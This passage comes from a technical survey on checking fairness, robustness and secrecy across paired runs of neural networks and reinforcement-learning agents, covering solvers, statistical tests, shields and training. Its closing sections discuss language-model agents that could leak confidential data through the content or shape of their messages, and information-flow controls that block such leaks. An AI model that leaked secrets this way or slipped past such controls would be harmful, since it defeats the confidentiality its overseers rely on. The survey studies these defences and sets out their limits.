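Solvers avoid most of these combinations by computing bounds. For incomes from 0 to 6, h₁ lies between 0 and 4, and so does A's h₂, so A's score lies between −4 and 4. These bounds allow either decision, so the solver splits the income range. For incomes up to 2, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at least 1 in both copies, so the network refuses both applicants. For incomes of 3.5 or more, h₁ is at least 1.5 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so it approves both. Only incomes between 2 and 3.5 need further splitting. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, works well when the bounds are tight, but it can still need exponentially many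 splits.

The solver gets tighter bounds if it uses the fact that the two copies share an income. B's score minus A's is always between 0 and 1, because h₁ cancels out. Computing each score's range separately would allow a difference of up to 8, since B's score can be as high as 4 and A's as low as −4.

Marzari and colleagues compared solvers on small trained agents, such as ones that balance a pole or land a simulated spacecraft. As the number of properties to check grew, methods based on bounds consistently beat exact solvers. These tests covered single inputs with sensor noise, so a two-copy check on the same networks would probably be harder. According to the survey, many of these tools also can't handle language models, because transformers use attention and softmax, which don't break down into linear pieces as ReLU units do.

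A yes-or-no answer does not show how many people a fault affects. In the toy network, the decisions differ over one twelfth of the income range. Computing such regions exactly is #P-hard, and the survey reports that approximating them can be much faster. On the VCAS benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the inputs that violate a single-input property. PREMAP, which approximates the region, covered 91% of it in 12.8 seconds.

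### Requirements that cover every input

Much of the research on neural networks concerns local requirements. A solver takes one known input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and checks that all nearby inputs get the same label. This takes only one copy of the network because the right label is given in advance. A global requirement covers every possible input, so there is no reference label and the solver has to compare the network's outputs on two inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) therefore classes local robustness as an ordinary safety property and global robustness as a relational one.

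Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, express global requirements with two small networks that a person builds by hand. One generates the inputs to be compared and passes each to its own copy of the trained network. The other combines the inputs and outputs into a single number, which is zero or more exactly when the requirement holds. The whole assembly is itself a network. "Its output is never negative" is a property of single inputs, so an existing solver can check it if it accepts networks of this shape. Their examples include:

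- *Dependency fairness.* The input network makes one version of a person for each value of the protected attribute, and every copy must choose the same class. An attribute with five values needs five copies. Four separate two-copy checks would also do, because all five decisions agree exactly when each of the other four agrees with the first.
- *Monotonicity.* Raising one input must never raise a given output. The definition in the paper lets the other inputs differ as well, which would force the output to depend on that one input alone. A usable version has to hold the others equal.
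- *Global robustness.* If two inputs differ by at most δ, their output scores may differ by at most ε.

Global robustness needs the tolerance ε because, without it, any two inputs that are close together would have to get the same class. A chain of small steps connects an income of €10,000 to one of €60,000, and the class could not change at any step, so only a network that gives everyone the same class would meet the requirement.

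Boetius and Leue consider dependency fairness too simple for real use. A developer can satisfy it by withholding the protected attribute from the network, although other features, such as a postcode, may still reveal that attribute. Their paper contains no experiments.

### Ignoring decisions that the network is unsure of

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, deal with the boundary problem differently. Classifiers often end with a softmax function, which turns the output scores into probabilities, and the largest probability is the network's confidence. Athavale and colleagues require two similar inputs to get the same class only if the confidence for at least one of them exceeds a threshold κ:

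∀x. ∀x′. (similar(x, x′) ∧ conf(x) > κ) → class(x) = class(x′)

For fairness, two inputs are "similar" if their protected attributes differ and their other features are equal or nearly equal. The threshold allows the class to change where the network's confidence is low.

If we read the toy network's score as the output for "approve" minus the output for "refuse", its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|score|)). At an income of €29,500, B's score is 0.9 and the confidence is 0.71, so the network still fails the check at a threshold of 0.7. It passes at 0.75, because wherever the two decisions differ, both scores are between −1 and 1, so the confidence is at most 0.73. But it still refuses A and approves B at incomes between €25,000 and €30,000. The threshold removes borderline applicants from the check, and they are the ones a small bias can hurt.

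The threshold is necessary for robustness but not always for fairness. If the two inputs must be equal in every feature except the protected attribute, a network can satisfy the fairness requirement without a threshold, provided its output doesn't depend on that attribute. The output can still depend on income. The boundary problem returns only when the other features may also differ slightly.

Athavale and colleagues extended Marabou, an exact solver for neural networks, and tested the extended version on networks with up to 50 neurons. One network predicts credit risk from German data, and another uses data from COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates whether defendants will reoffend.

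| Data | Protected attribute | Threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | gender | 0.5 | fair | 10 s |
| German credit | age | 0.5 | fair | 11 s |
| COMPAS | gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | fair | 171 min |

The German credit network has two outputs, so its confidence is never below 0.5, and the two proofs cover practically every decision. The proof for COMPAS at 0.999 took about 400 times as long as finding the counterexample at 0.99. It also establishes little, because it covers only decisions where the network's confidence is almost 1.

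Softmax is a curve, so the tool approximates it with straight segments and bounds. The resulting error in the confidence is negligible for two outputs, but can reach 0.17 for three, as in COMPAS, and 0.33 for five. When Athavale and colleagues ran the original network on the counterexample for ethnicity, its confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, but the method can't decide the range in between.

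### Three trained agents

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, applied two-copy checks to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their tool, diffRL, checked a video-streaming agent (Pensieve), an agent that allocates radio capacity (CMARS) and one that controls how fast a computer sends data (Aurora):

| Agent | Inputs | ReLU units in one copy | Possible actions |
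|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 25 | 448 or 896 | 6 bitrates |
| CMARS | 19 | 64 or 96 | 15 or 30 allocation levels |
| Aurora | 9 | 256 | any change in sending rate |

One copy of the network receives an input x from the chosen ranges, and the other receives x + s, where s is a change within set limits. For robustness, every feature may change by up to 0.01. For monotonicity, only selected features may change, and only in one direction. For example, a higher measured connection speed should not make Pensieve choose a much lower bitrate. A fairness or secrecy check would work the same way but change only the protected or secret feature. Zangooei and colleagues did not test one.

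Pensieve and CMARS take the action with the largest output. Solvers handle this badly when the input can vary, because any action's output might be the largest. diffRL therefore lists the forbidden pairs of actions and checks each pair separately, for example whether one copy can select the highest bitrate while the other selects the lowest. The property fails exactly when at least one of these pairs is possible.

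Only large changes counted as violations. For Pensieve, forbidding a fall of three or more bitrate levels ruled out six pairs of actions. For CMARS with 30 levels, forbidding changes of 16 or more ruled out 105 pairs in one direction and 210 in both. With a ten-minute limit per pair, checking all 210 could take one solver up to 35 hours. Strict fairness would forbid every pair of different actions, which is 30 pairs for Pensieve and 870 for the 30-level CMARS.

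### How far the solvers got

Zangooei and colleagues compared Marabou with two other solvers. Gurobi, a general-purpose optimiser, represents each undecided ReLU unit by a yes-or-no variable, and Alpha-Beta-CROWN uses branch-and-bound. No solver was best in every case. Gurobi solved every query about the two-layer CMARS networks but timed out on some queries about the three-layer ones. For the three-layer network with 15 levels, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi. Marabou could not process Pensieve's architecture.

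Halving the width of Pensieve's layers reduced the number of unanswered questions by about 45%, and the smaller agent earned nearly the same reward during training. A designer who expects to verify an agent therefore has good reason to try a smaller network first. For the larger version, about 60% of the answers came from only one of the two solvers, while the other timed out.

The range of inputs also affected whether the solvers could answer. For Pensieve, they answered most questions over 60% or 80% of each feature's range, but timed out on many more over the full ranges. For Aurora, all three solvers proved all three properties over 70% of each range. Over the full ranges, Gurobi found violations of all three properties, and the other two solvers gave no answer.

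These proofs cover the middle 70% of each input's range. Aurora has nine inputs, so that is about 4% of the possible inputs by volume (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). Most situations that occur in practice may fall within this region, but the proofs don't establish that.

Some counterexamples were severe. In a CMARS network with 30 levels, an input change of 0.001 raised the allocation from 3 units to 29 when the system was nearly idle. In another case, with half-full queues, the allocation fell from 9 units to 1. A tester who checked a few hand-picked inputs could easily miss such cases.

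Violations of the bitrate property became rarer as the larger Pensieve agent learned, but the answers to some questions changed from "safe" to "unsafe" after further training.

Aurora samples its action from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the network supplies only the average. diffRL compares the averages for two inputs and reports a violation if one is at least 0.25, which favours a faster rate, and the other is at most −0.25. Zangooei and colleagues put the resulting chance of opposite actions at about 40%, but their formula gives at least 48%. diffRL cannot yet check agents that sample from a list of separate actions, because softmax is not piecewise linear.

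### Comparing groups by sampling

Group fairness compares rates instead of individuals. For instance, it may require a network to give a certain label to men and women at rates that differ by at most 0.1. In 2021, Sun, Sun and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, proposed checking this with a Markov chain learned from samples:

1. Draw random inputs and run the network on each.
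2. Record each result as a short path, such as "start, male, label 1".
3. Estimate the chain's transition probabilities from the frequencies in these paths.
4. Use a model checker to compute the probability of each label for each group, and compare the groups.

The steps of this chain all belong to one decision, whereas the induced chain of an MDP describes events over time. The states can include groups of values inside the network, which helps locate the units that contribute most to a gap. If the only states are sex and the label, the chain is just a table of frequencies.

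For a network trained on census data, the estimated probability of label 1 was 0.848 for women and 0.880 for men, a gap of 0.031. A network trained on the German credit data failed because its gap between age groups, 0.168, was above the limit. Adjusting its weights reduced the gap to 0.113, which was still too large, and lowered its accuracy from 100% to 94.5%. The method also works for recurrent networks, and took about half an hour per protected attribute on one that detects toxic comments.

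The guarantee is "probably approximately correct": with the settings in these tests, the estimated gap should be within 0.01 of the true gap with a probability of at least 90%. A larger error remains possible, whereas a solver's proof allows none. The requirement is also weaker, because a network can favour some women and some men in equal numbers and still pass.

The reported sample sizes are too small for the stated accuracy. For the census network, the formula that Sun and colleagues give requires about 50,000 samples for each sex, but they used 2,850 in all. With that many, the estimate would be within 0.01 of the true gap only a little more than half the time. The verdict is still reliable, because the estimated gap of 0.031 is more than five standard errors below the limit of 0.1.

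The choice of inputs is a bigger concern. For the census, credit and bank data, Sun and colleagues drew every feature independently and uniformly. This removes any link between sex and features such as occupation, so the check cannot detect discrimination that occurs through those features. A regulator who wants to know the rates among real applicants would have to sample from real applications, which the method allows.

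### From one decision to a whole run

diffRL and the other two-copy methods examine one decision at a time, while fairness and non-interference, as defined for an MDP, concern whole runs. A proof about single decisions extends to runs under certain conditions. Suppose a state consists of a public part z, such as income and debt, and a protected attribute that never changes. Two conditions are enough:

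- *The policy treats the pair alike.* For every z, it chooses each action with the same probability whatever the attribute is.
- *The environment treats the pair alike.* For every z and every action, the next public part has the same probabilities whatever the attribute is.

If two runs start with the same public part, every sequence of public states and actions then has the same probability in both. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The probabilities are equal at the start. If they are equal after t steps, they are also equal after t + 1, because the policy chooses its next action with the same probabilities in both runs and the environment responds with the same probabilities. The equality is exact for any number of steps. The same proof works for non-interference, with a secret in place of the protected attribute.

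A two-copy solver can prove the condition on a deterministic policy without building a Markov chain. The designer still has to justify the condition on the environment, which holds in the four-state lending model but not in the secrecy example of Ábrahám and colleagues, where the policy "always α" leaks the secret. If the environment treats two people differently, the policy may have to make different decisions about them to give them equal outcomes.

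An agent with memory needs a stronger check. A recurrent network could make the same decision for A and B today, store the applicant's sex in its memory, and use it in a decision next month. Comparing decisions only when the two copies have equal memories would miss this. The solver also has to show that the memories stay equal, or at least that any difference never affects an action.

The two-copy check can also raise false alarms. A solver may find a pair of inputs that no run reaches, such as a combination of income and debt that the lender's application form rejects. Zangooei and colleagues suggest narrowing the permitted inputs when this happens. The check's proofs remain valid, because a property that holds for all inputs also holds for those that occur.

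A gap that is within tolerance for each decision can exceed it over a whole run. Suppose a bank's agent reviews every account once a month, closing A's with probability 0.010 and B's with probability 0.015. The monthly gap of 0.005 is a tenth of the 0.05 tolerance used for the lender. But after 60 months, A's account is still open with probability 0.547 and B's with probability 0.404, a gap of 0.143.

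This growth has a general limit if the environment treats the pair alike. If the two probabilities of any set of actions differ by at most δ at each decision, the two probabilities of any outcome within T decisions differ by at most T × δ. For the bank, this bound is 60 × 0.005 = 0.3, about twice the true gap. For the bound to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 over five years, the monthly gap would have to be below about 0.0008.

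A tolerance on the size of an action gives no such limit. Once two runs take slightly different actions, they are in different states, and a property that compares inputs that differ only in the protected feature no longer applies to them. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors compound. Aurora, for example, multiplies its previous sending rate by a new factor at each step. If one copy's factor is 1% higher every time, its rate is 2.7 times the other's after 100 steps.

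## What can be guaranteed when the environment cannot be modelled in full?

Checking a trained policy exactly requires the probability of every transition in the environment. Nobody can write down these probabilities for a chat server under load or for the habits of a bank's customers. But a developer can often run the agent thousands of times, record what happens, and use the records to support a claim about a multi-run property with a known risk of error. Other methods act on the agent instead, by correcting its decisions, shaping its training or restricting where its outputs can go.

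### Testing runs in pairs

Statistical model checking draws random runs of a system and tests a claim about their probabilities. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Wang, Nalluri and colleagues, 2021) extended it to multi-run properties of Markov chains. Ábrahám and colleagues recommended this direction because exact checking takes so much computation.

If a property compares runs step by step, each sample is a pair of runs or a larger tuple. For example, to check the claim that two robots collide within 20 steps with probability below 0.1, the checker repeatedly draws one run for each robot and records whether the two collide. It never builds a combined model of all pairs of states. If a property compares two final probabilities, such as two applicants' chances of a loan, the checker draws runs for each applicant and counts separately how often each one gets the loan.

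The test of Wang and colleagues is sequential, so the number of runs depends on the results so far. To test whether a lender's gap is at most 0.05, it proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a margin around the threshold, say 0.01, and an error rate, say 1% for each kind of mistake.
2. Draw one run for applicant A and one for applicant B, and update the counts of granted loans.
3. Find two hypotheses that are hard to tell apart given these counts, one with a gap of 0.04 and one with a gap of 0.06.
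4. Compute how much more likely the counts are under one hypothesis than under the other. Stop if the ratio exceeds 99 to 1, and otherwise draw again.

Gaps between 0.04 and 0.06 form the indifference region. The error rates hold only if the true gap lies outside it. With a margin of zero, the two hypotheses would be identical and no data could separate them.

### How many runs a gap of 0.05 takes

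Take the trained lender that gives A a 0.753 chance of a loan and B a 0.747 chance. Each pair of runs gives a difference of 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of about 0.375. A standard approximation for sequential tests then gives:

pairs needed ≈ ln 99 × 0.375 / (0.02 × distance of the true gap from 0.05)

The indifference region is 0.02 wide. The lender's true gap of 0.006 is 0.044 below the 0.05 threshold, so the test needs about 2,000 pairs. It would need about 8,600 for a lender with a true gap of 0.04. If the region narrows to between 0.049 and 0.051, the test needs about 20,000 pairs for the first lender and about 860,000 for one with a true gap of 0.049.

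This formula does not depend on the number of states. Wang and colleagues tested a program whose threads run in random order and leak a secret through a public output. With 100 threads, its Markov chain has at least 100! states. The test found the leak in half a second, after about 650 runs. When they made the indifference region ten times narrower, the test needed about ten times as many runs, as expected from the formula when the true value is well away from the threshold. They also found a timing leak in the login code of a real chat server, using between 370 and 6,200 samples.

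Both results are violations. A test also confirmed a property for a protocol that lets a group of diners learn whether one of them paid the bill without learning who. For 1,000 diners and a tolerance of 0.05, the test took about 1,100 runs, and 98 of 100 repetitions gave the right answer.

Anyone who reuses the non-interference formula should know that it accepts gaps up to twice its stated tolerance. One side of the formula is the probability that "if the secret is 0, the program ends with output 0". A run with the other secret satisfies this condition whatever the output. Because the program picks its secret by a fair coin toss, half of all runs satisfy it automatically, and the two sides differ by only half the real gap. A tolerance of 0.05 would therefore accept a gap of 0.1. Setting the secret before each run, instead of tossing a coin, avoids the problem. The reported violations are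 unaffected.

Sampling can provide strong evidence that two probabilities differ, but it cannot confirm that they are exactly equal. Two probabilities of 0.75 produce almost the same data as probabilities of 0.75 and 0.750001, and however many runs the tester draws, a smaller gap remains possible. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many runs. The tester must also be able to tell from a finite run whether an event occurred, so "the loan is eventually granted" has to become "the loan is granted within 30 days".

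### A Bayesian version

In *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\**, Das and Prabhakar (2022) start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown probabilities. Their test computes the Bayes factor, which is the likelihood of the data if the claim is true divided by their likelihood if it is false, with both averaged over the prior. With error limits of 1%, the test accepts the claim when the factor reaches 100 and rejects it when the factor falls to 1/100.

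Suppose the claim is that two robots collide with probability at most 0.5, and the prior treats all probabilities as equally plausible. After n runs without a collision, the Bayes factor is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, which is 31 after four runs and 511 after eight. The tool doubles its sample each time, so it stops at eight runs. Das and Prabhakar report the same number of runs for grids where the robots start too far apart to meet.

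Das and Prabhakar's implementation of the sequential test did not finish within 30 minutes on those grids. They explain that the permitted range from 0 to 0.5 has an edge at 0, so the indifference region always contains a collision probability of 0. But a test does not need a margin at 0, because no probability can be lower. The single-probability test of Wang and colleagues, with a margin of 0.01 around 0.5, would stop after 115 collision-free runs. The failure therefore seems to come from how Das and Prabhakar set up the comparison.

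Where both methods finished, the Bayesian test often needed far fewer runs. On a four-by-four grid with a limit of three steps, it took 20 runs on average, compared with 256 for the sequential test with a margin of 0.01. With a limit of eight steps, where the claim was false, the Bayesian test took slightly more runs than the sequential test (3,818 compared with 3,604).

For simple formulas, the Bayesian test needs no indifference region, but its error limit is an average over the prior, so the test can be wrong much more than 1% of the time for a particular system whose probability lies just above the threshold. The prior had only a minor effect on the number of runs in the experiments.

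The Bayesian method has a clearer advantage for nested formulas, such as "the first robot probably reaches its goal, and at every step before that it probably avoids the second". Checking these requires further sampling for each sampled run to estimate the inner probability. The Bayesian tool took at most about six seconds on these problems, while the sequential test finished none of them within 30 minutes. But for nested formulas the Bayesian test does have an indifference region and may return "undecided".

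### Sampling the policies too

These tests assume that everything undetermined in the system is random. If a journalist or a thread scheduler still has choices, the tester also has to sample policies. A policy written as a table of actions for every possible history would be far too large to store. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) instead represents each policy by one number, the seed of a random number generator.

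*Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) describes how a seed can define a policy. At each step, the program hashes the seed together with the history so far, and the resulting number determines the action. The same seed and history always give the same action, so the program can draw many runs of one policy. A separate generator supplies the environment's chance events. *Lightweight Verification of Hyperproperties* (2023) applies this kind of sampling to multi-run properties. If a formula compares two policies, the tester can draw two seeds, one for each policy.

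Testing many policies increases the risk of a false alarm. If 1,000 policies are all fair and each test has a 1% error rate, about ten will look unfair. Reducing each test's error rate to 0.001% brings the risk of any false alarm back to 1%, but requires about 2.5 times as many runs per policy.

If the search finds a violation, the tester can use the seed to reproduce the offending policy and confirm the result with fresh runs. A failed search provides much less information. If 1,000 random seeds all pass and each test is reliable, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of seeds violate the property. But an attacker can deliberately choose a rare policy that violates it. If a leak requires the right choice between two actions at each of 20 steps, only about one seed in a million produces it, and 1,000 draws have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. If the claim is instead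 that some fair policy exists, finding one supports the claim, but a failed search does not settle it.

### Shields that correct decisions

A fairness shield, which sometimes reverses an agent's decisions, does not need a model of how the agent reaches them. The usual measure of fairness is the difference between two groups' approval rates so far. The shield can compute this difference from a single run, so it can enforce the fairness requirement while the system is operating.

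*Fairness Shields* (2024) presents four types of deterministic shield. The simplest covers a known number of decisions and keeps every run fair at the end of that period while limiting the loss caused by its interventions. The other three cover repeated periods, either reusing a shield computed in advance or computing a new one each time. These three can fail if a group appears too rarely. For example, if only three women apply in a period, their approval rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and all of these may be too far from the men's rate. In tests on standard datasets, the loss of utility was usually small. It grew as the permitted gap between groups shrank, and it was smaller for classifiers already trained to be fair.

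Cano and colleagues' energy shields are randomised instead. One is for the website whose two advertisers paid the same amount. When a decision favours the leading company, this shield reverses it with probability 4(μ − 0.5)², where μ is the first company's share so far. The probability is 4% at a share of 0.6 and 16% at 0.7.

If the unshielded website picks the first company 65% of the time, this shield is too weak. The share settles where the two influences balance:

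μ = 0.65 × (1 − 4(μ − 0.5)²)

The solution is about 0.615. To bring the share to exactly 0.5, the shield must still reverse about 23% of the first company's selections when the share is 0.5. Cano and colleagues do this by moving the curve's lowest point below 0.5.

In the long run, the shield then reverses 0.65 × 0.23, or 15%, of all decisions. This is the difference between the original share and the target, and no shield could reach the target with fewer reversals, because each reversal changes the count by only one.

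In the long term, Cano and colleagues guarantee that the share converges to the target with probability 1. Their short-term guarantee is weaker. For a shield that settles at 0.5, the probability of a share outside 0.4 to 0.6 after t decisions is at most 2e^(−t/3200). This bound falls below 1% only after about 17,000 decisions, whereas a standard bound for an unshielded fair coin does so after 265. The shield's bound also assumes that the unshielded share already lies in the permitted range, so it does not cover an unshielded share of 0.65. Cano and colleagues therefore combine it with an exact calculation for the early decisions.

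These results assume that decisions are independent and have a fixed probability. The shield can estimate this probability if it is unknown. If the probability changes unpredictably, no useful shield can guarantee convergence to a chosen point, but the long-run share still stays within limits. For the curve above, these limits are 0.25 and 0.75. The paper also tests a much steeper curve, 1 − e^(−128(μ − 0.5)²), which keeps the share between about 0.43 and 0.57.

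Cano and colleagues compared their shield with two of the earlier ones on 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and training method. Each result covers 500 people. All three shields had to keep the gap in approval rates below 0.15, and the energy shield also had a long-run target of 0.075.

| Shield | Average gap after a third of the run | Average gap at the end | Average number of reversals |
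|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.043 | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Static-Fair | 0.045 | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The energy shield achieved the smallest average gap by reversing about 5% of decisions. The Dynamic shield reversed about 1% and allowed a larger gap. For one classifier trained on German credit data, the energy shield ended with a gap of 0.095, above its long-run target. This is consistent with the guarantee, which does not require a run to have reached that target after 500 people.

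Group shields can also create unequal treatment of individuals. If men have the higher approval rate, the energy shield may reverse a man's approval but not that of a woman with the same income and debt. The shield uses the protected attribute to equalise the groups' rates, so a two-copy check of the shielded system could find a violation even if the original network's decisions did not depend on sex.

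### Training towards a formula

A developer can also include a multi-run property in the training objective. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) does this with formulas in HyperLTL, a logic that compares individual runs without probabilities. In one example, a firefighter and a medic move around a grid. The medic must not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire, and the two must stay close enough to communicate. The formula begins with ∀τ₁ ∃τ₂, meaning "for every run of the firefighter there is a run of the medic such that …".

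HypRL first uses Skolemization, a standard technique from logic, to remove the alternation between "for every" and "there is". This replaces the medic's run with a function that takes the firefighter's run and returns a suitable run for the medic. Training then has to find this function, so the medic's policy can depend on what the firefighter has done.

Next, HypRL replaces true and false with a score. "The robot is at its goal" becomes 1 minus the distance to the goal, so the score is 1 on arrival and falls with distance. "The two robots are not in the same cell" becomes the distance between them minus 1, which is −1 in a collision. The other parts of the formula combine these numbers:

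- "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores.
- "A or B" takes the higher.
- "Always A" takes the lowest score over all steps.
- "Eventually A" takes the highest.

Suppose the distances between two robots over three steps are 3, 1 and 2. The scores for avoiding a collision are 2, 0 and 1, so "always avoid a collision" scores 0. If both robots also reach their goals, each goal scores 1, and the whole run scores 0. HypRL uses such scores as rewards for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

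Hsu and colleagues compared HypRL with the same learning algorithm alone and with a shield that blocked unsafe moves. The table shows average steps to the goal and average collisions after 1,000 training episodes on four maps:

| Map | Steps, learning alone | Steps, shield | Steps, HypRL | Collisions, learning alone | Collisions, shield | Collisions, HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
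| Pentagon | 36.5 | 75.2 | 11.9 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 12.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT | 41.3 | 33.5 | 23.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

HypRL found the shortest routes on three maps, but on two of them its robots still collided, and did so more often on average than with learning alone, although the standard errors are large. In the fire example on a three-by-three grid, HypRL reduced the time to rescue all victims from 787 steps to 144. The firefighter needed an average of 19 steps to put out all the fires, while the best route takes four.

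Training towards a formula therefore does not guarantee that the trained policy satisfies it. Hsu and colleagues prove results about an optimal network, but reinforcement learning may not find one. The score can also favour the wrong policy. Suppose the first of two policies always reaches both goals without a collision but brings the robots into neighbouring cells, so every run scores 0. The second keeps them further apart in 90% of runs, which score 1, but lets them collide in the other 10%, which score −1. The second policy has the higher average score, 0.8, even though only the first always satisfies the formula.

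Training also weakens the "for every" requirement. HypRL trains both agents to score well together, so the medic mostly encounters runs produced by a cooperative firefighter. A high score does not show that the medic could respond to every possible firefighter.

A developer who wants a guarantee has to check the policy after training, either exactly or by sampling. A few successful runs are not enough, because even after 100 independent runs without a collision, the policy's true collision rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

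### Language-model agents and information flow

A language-model agent's next action can depend on the whole conversation, including documents and tool results, so the conversation is part of its state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, too many for any checker to list. Sampling still works for a fixed set of situations. A tester could give the office assistant the same request thousands of times, with and without a planned sale in the confidential memo, and compare how often it answers in two sentences. But the result applies only to the requests tested, and a journalist can send different ones.

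Developers can instead enforce secrecy in the software around the model. Information-flow control attaches labels such as "secret" or "public" to data and blocks any transfer that breaks the rules for those labels. *SPA* (2026) describes one such system, FIDES, which labels the agent's context for confidentiality and for trustworthiness by combining the labels of everything the agent has seen. Once the assistant has read the memo, its context is secret, and the software can block every message to the journalist. This also stops the leak through the number of sentences, because the rule does not depend on the message's content.

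The drawback is that the assistant can no longer send a harmless summary of last week's press releases. *GIF* (2026) explains that strict non-interference is too strong a target inside a language model, since any token may slightly affect any later one, and proposes measuring how much information about an input appears in an output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls precise label tracking through a language model an open challenge. Another option is to hide sensitive values from the part of the agent that plans its actions, which FIDES can also do, according to *APPA* (2026).

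The guarantee such a system gives depends on which flows it tracks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's secrecy guarantee ignores leaks through control flow. For example, an agent might read a secret and use it to choose which of two public messages to send. Neither message contains secret data, but the choice reveals something about the secret. The paper offers a stronger, probabilistic form of non-interference for agent programs. This guarantee is "termination-insensitive", so it does not cover what an observer learns from whether the program finishes.

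*APPA* tries to make such controls less disruptive by giving a blocked agent an approved way to continue. No attack succeeded in 1,320 test episodes with its protection switched on, and utility was between 64% and 91%. If these episodes were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate would be below about 0.23% at 95% confidence. But real attackers adapt to the defence, so the system's proofs about permitted flows are better evidence than this count. Those proofs depend on correct labels and policies, and on every output passing through the software that enforces the policies.

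### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | Main assumptions | Strength of the guarantee | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test of one policy | Independent, representative runs; for the sequential test, a true value outside the indifference region | A chosen error rate, such as 1% | Exact equality, events after the deadline, other conditions of use |
| Search over random policies | A simulator that accepts any permitted action | A chosen error rate for a violation; otherwise only a limit on how common violations are | Rare policies, including those a skilled attacker would choose |
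| Fairness shield for a fixed period | A known number of decisions and correct group labels | Every run | Equal treatment of individuals |
| Energy shield | Independent decisions with stable probabilities | High probability in the short term, probability 1 in the limit | Equal treatment of individuals, most early decisions |
| HypRL | A simulator and full observation of the state | None for the policy that training produces | Whether the policy satisfies the formula |
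| Information-flow control | Correct labels and no route around the software | Every run, for the flows that the system tracks | Untracked flows, such as timing or, in some systems, control flow |

A developer can combine these methods, but has to test the combination. A shield changes the agent's decisions and adds memory, so a statistical result for the agent alone does not apply to the shielded system. The result also stops holding if the developer retrains the network or if the population it serves changes. Information-flow control is less sensitive to retraining, because its rules apply to whatever the new network outputs.
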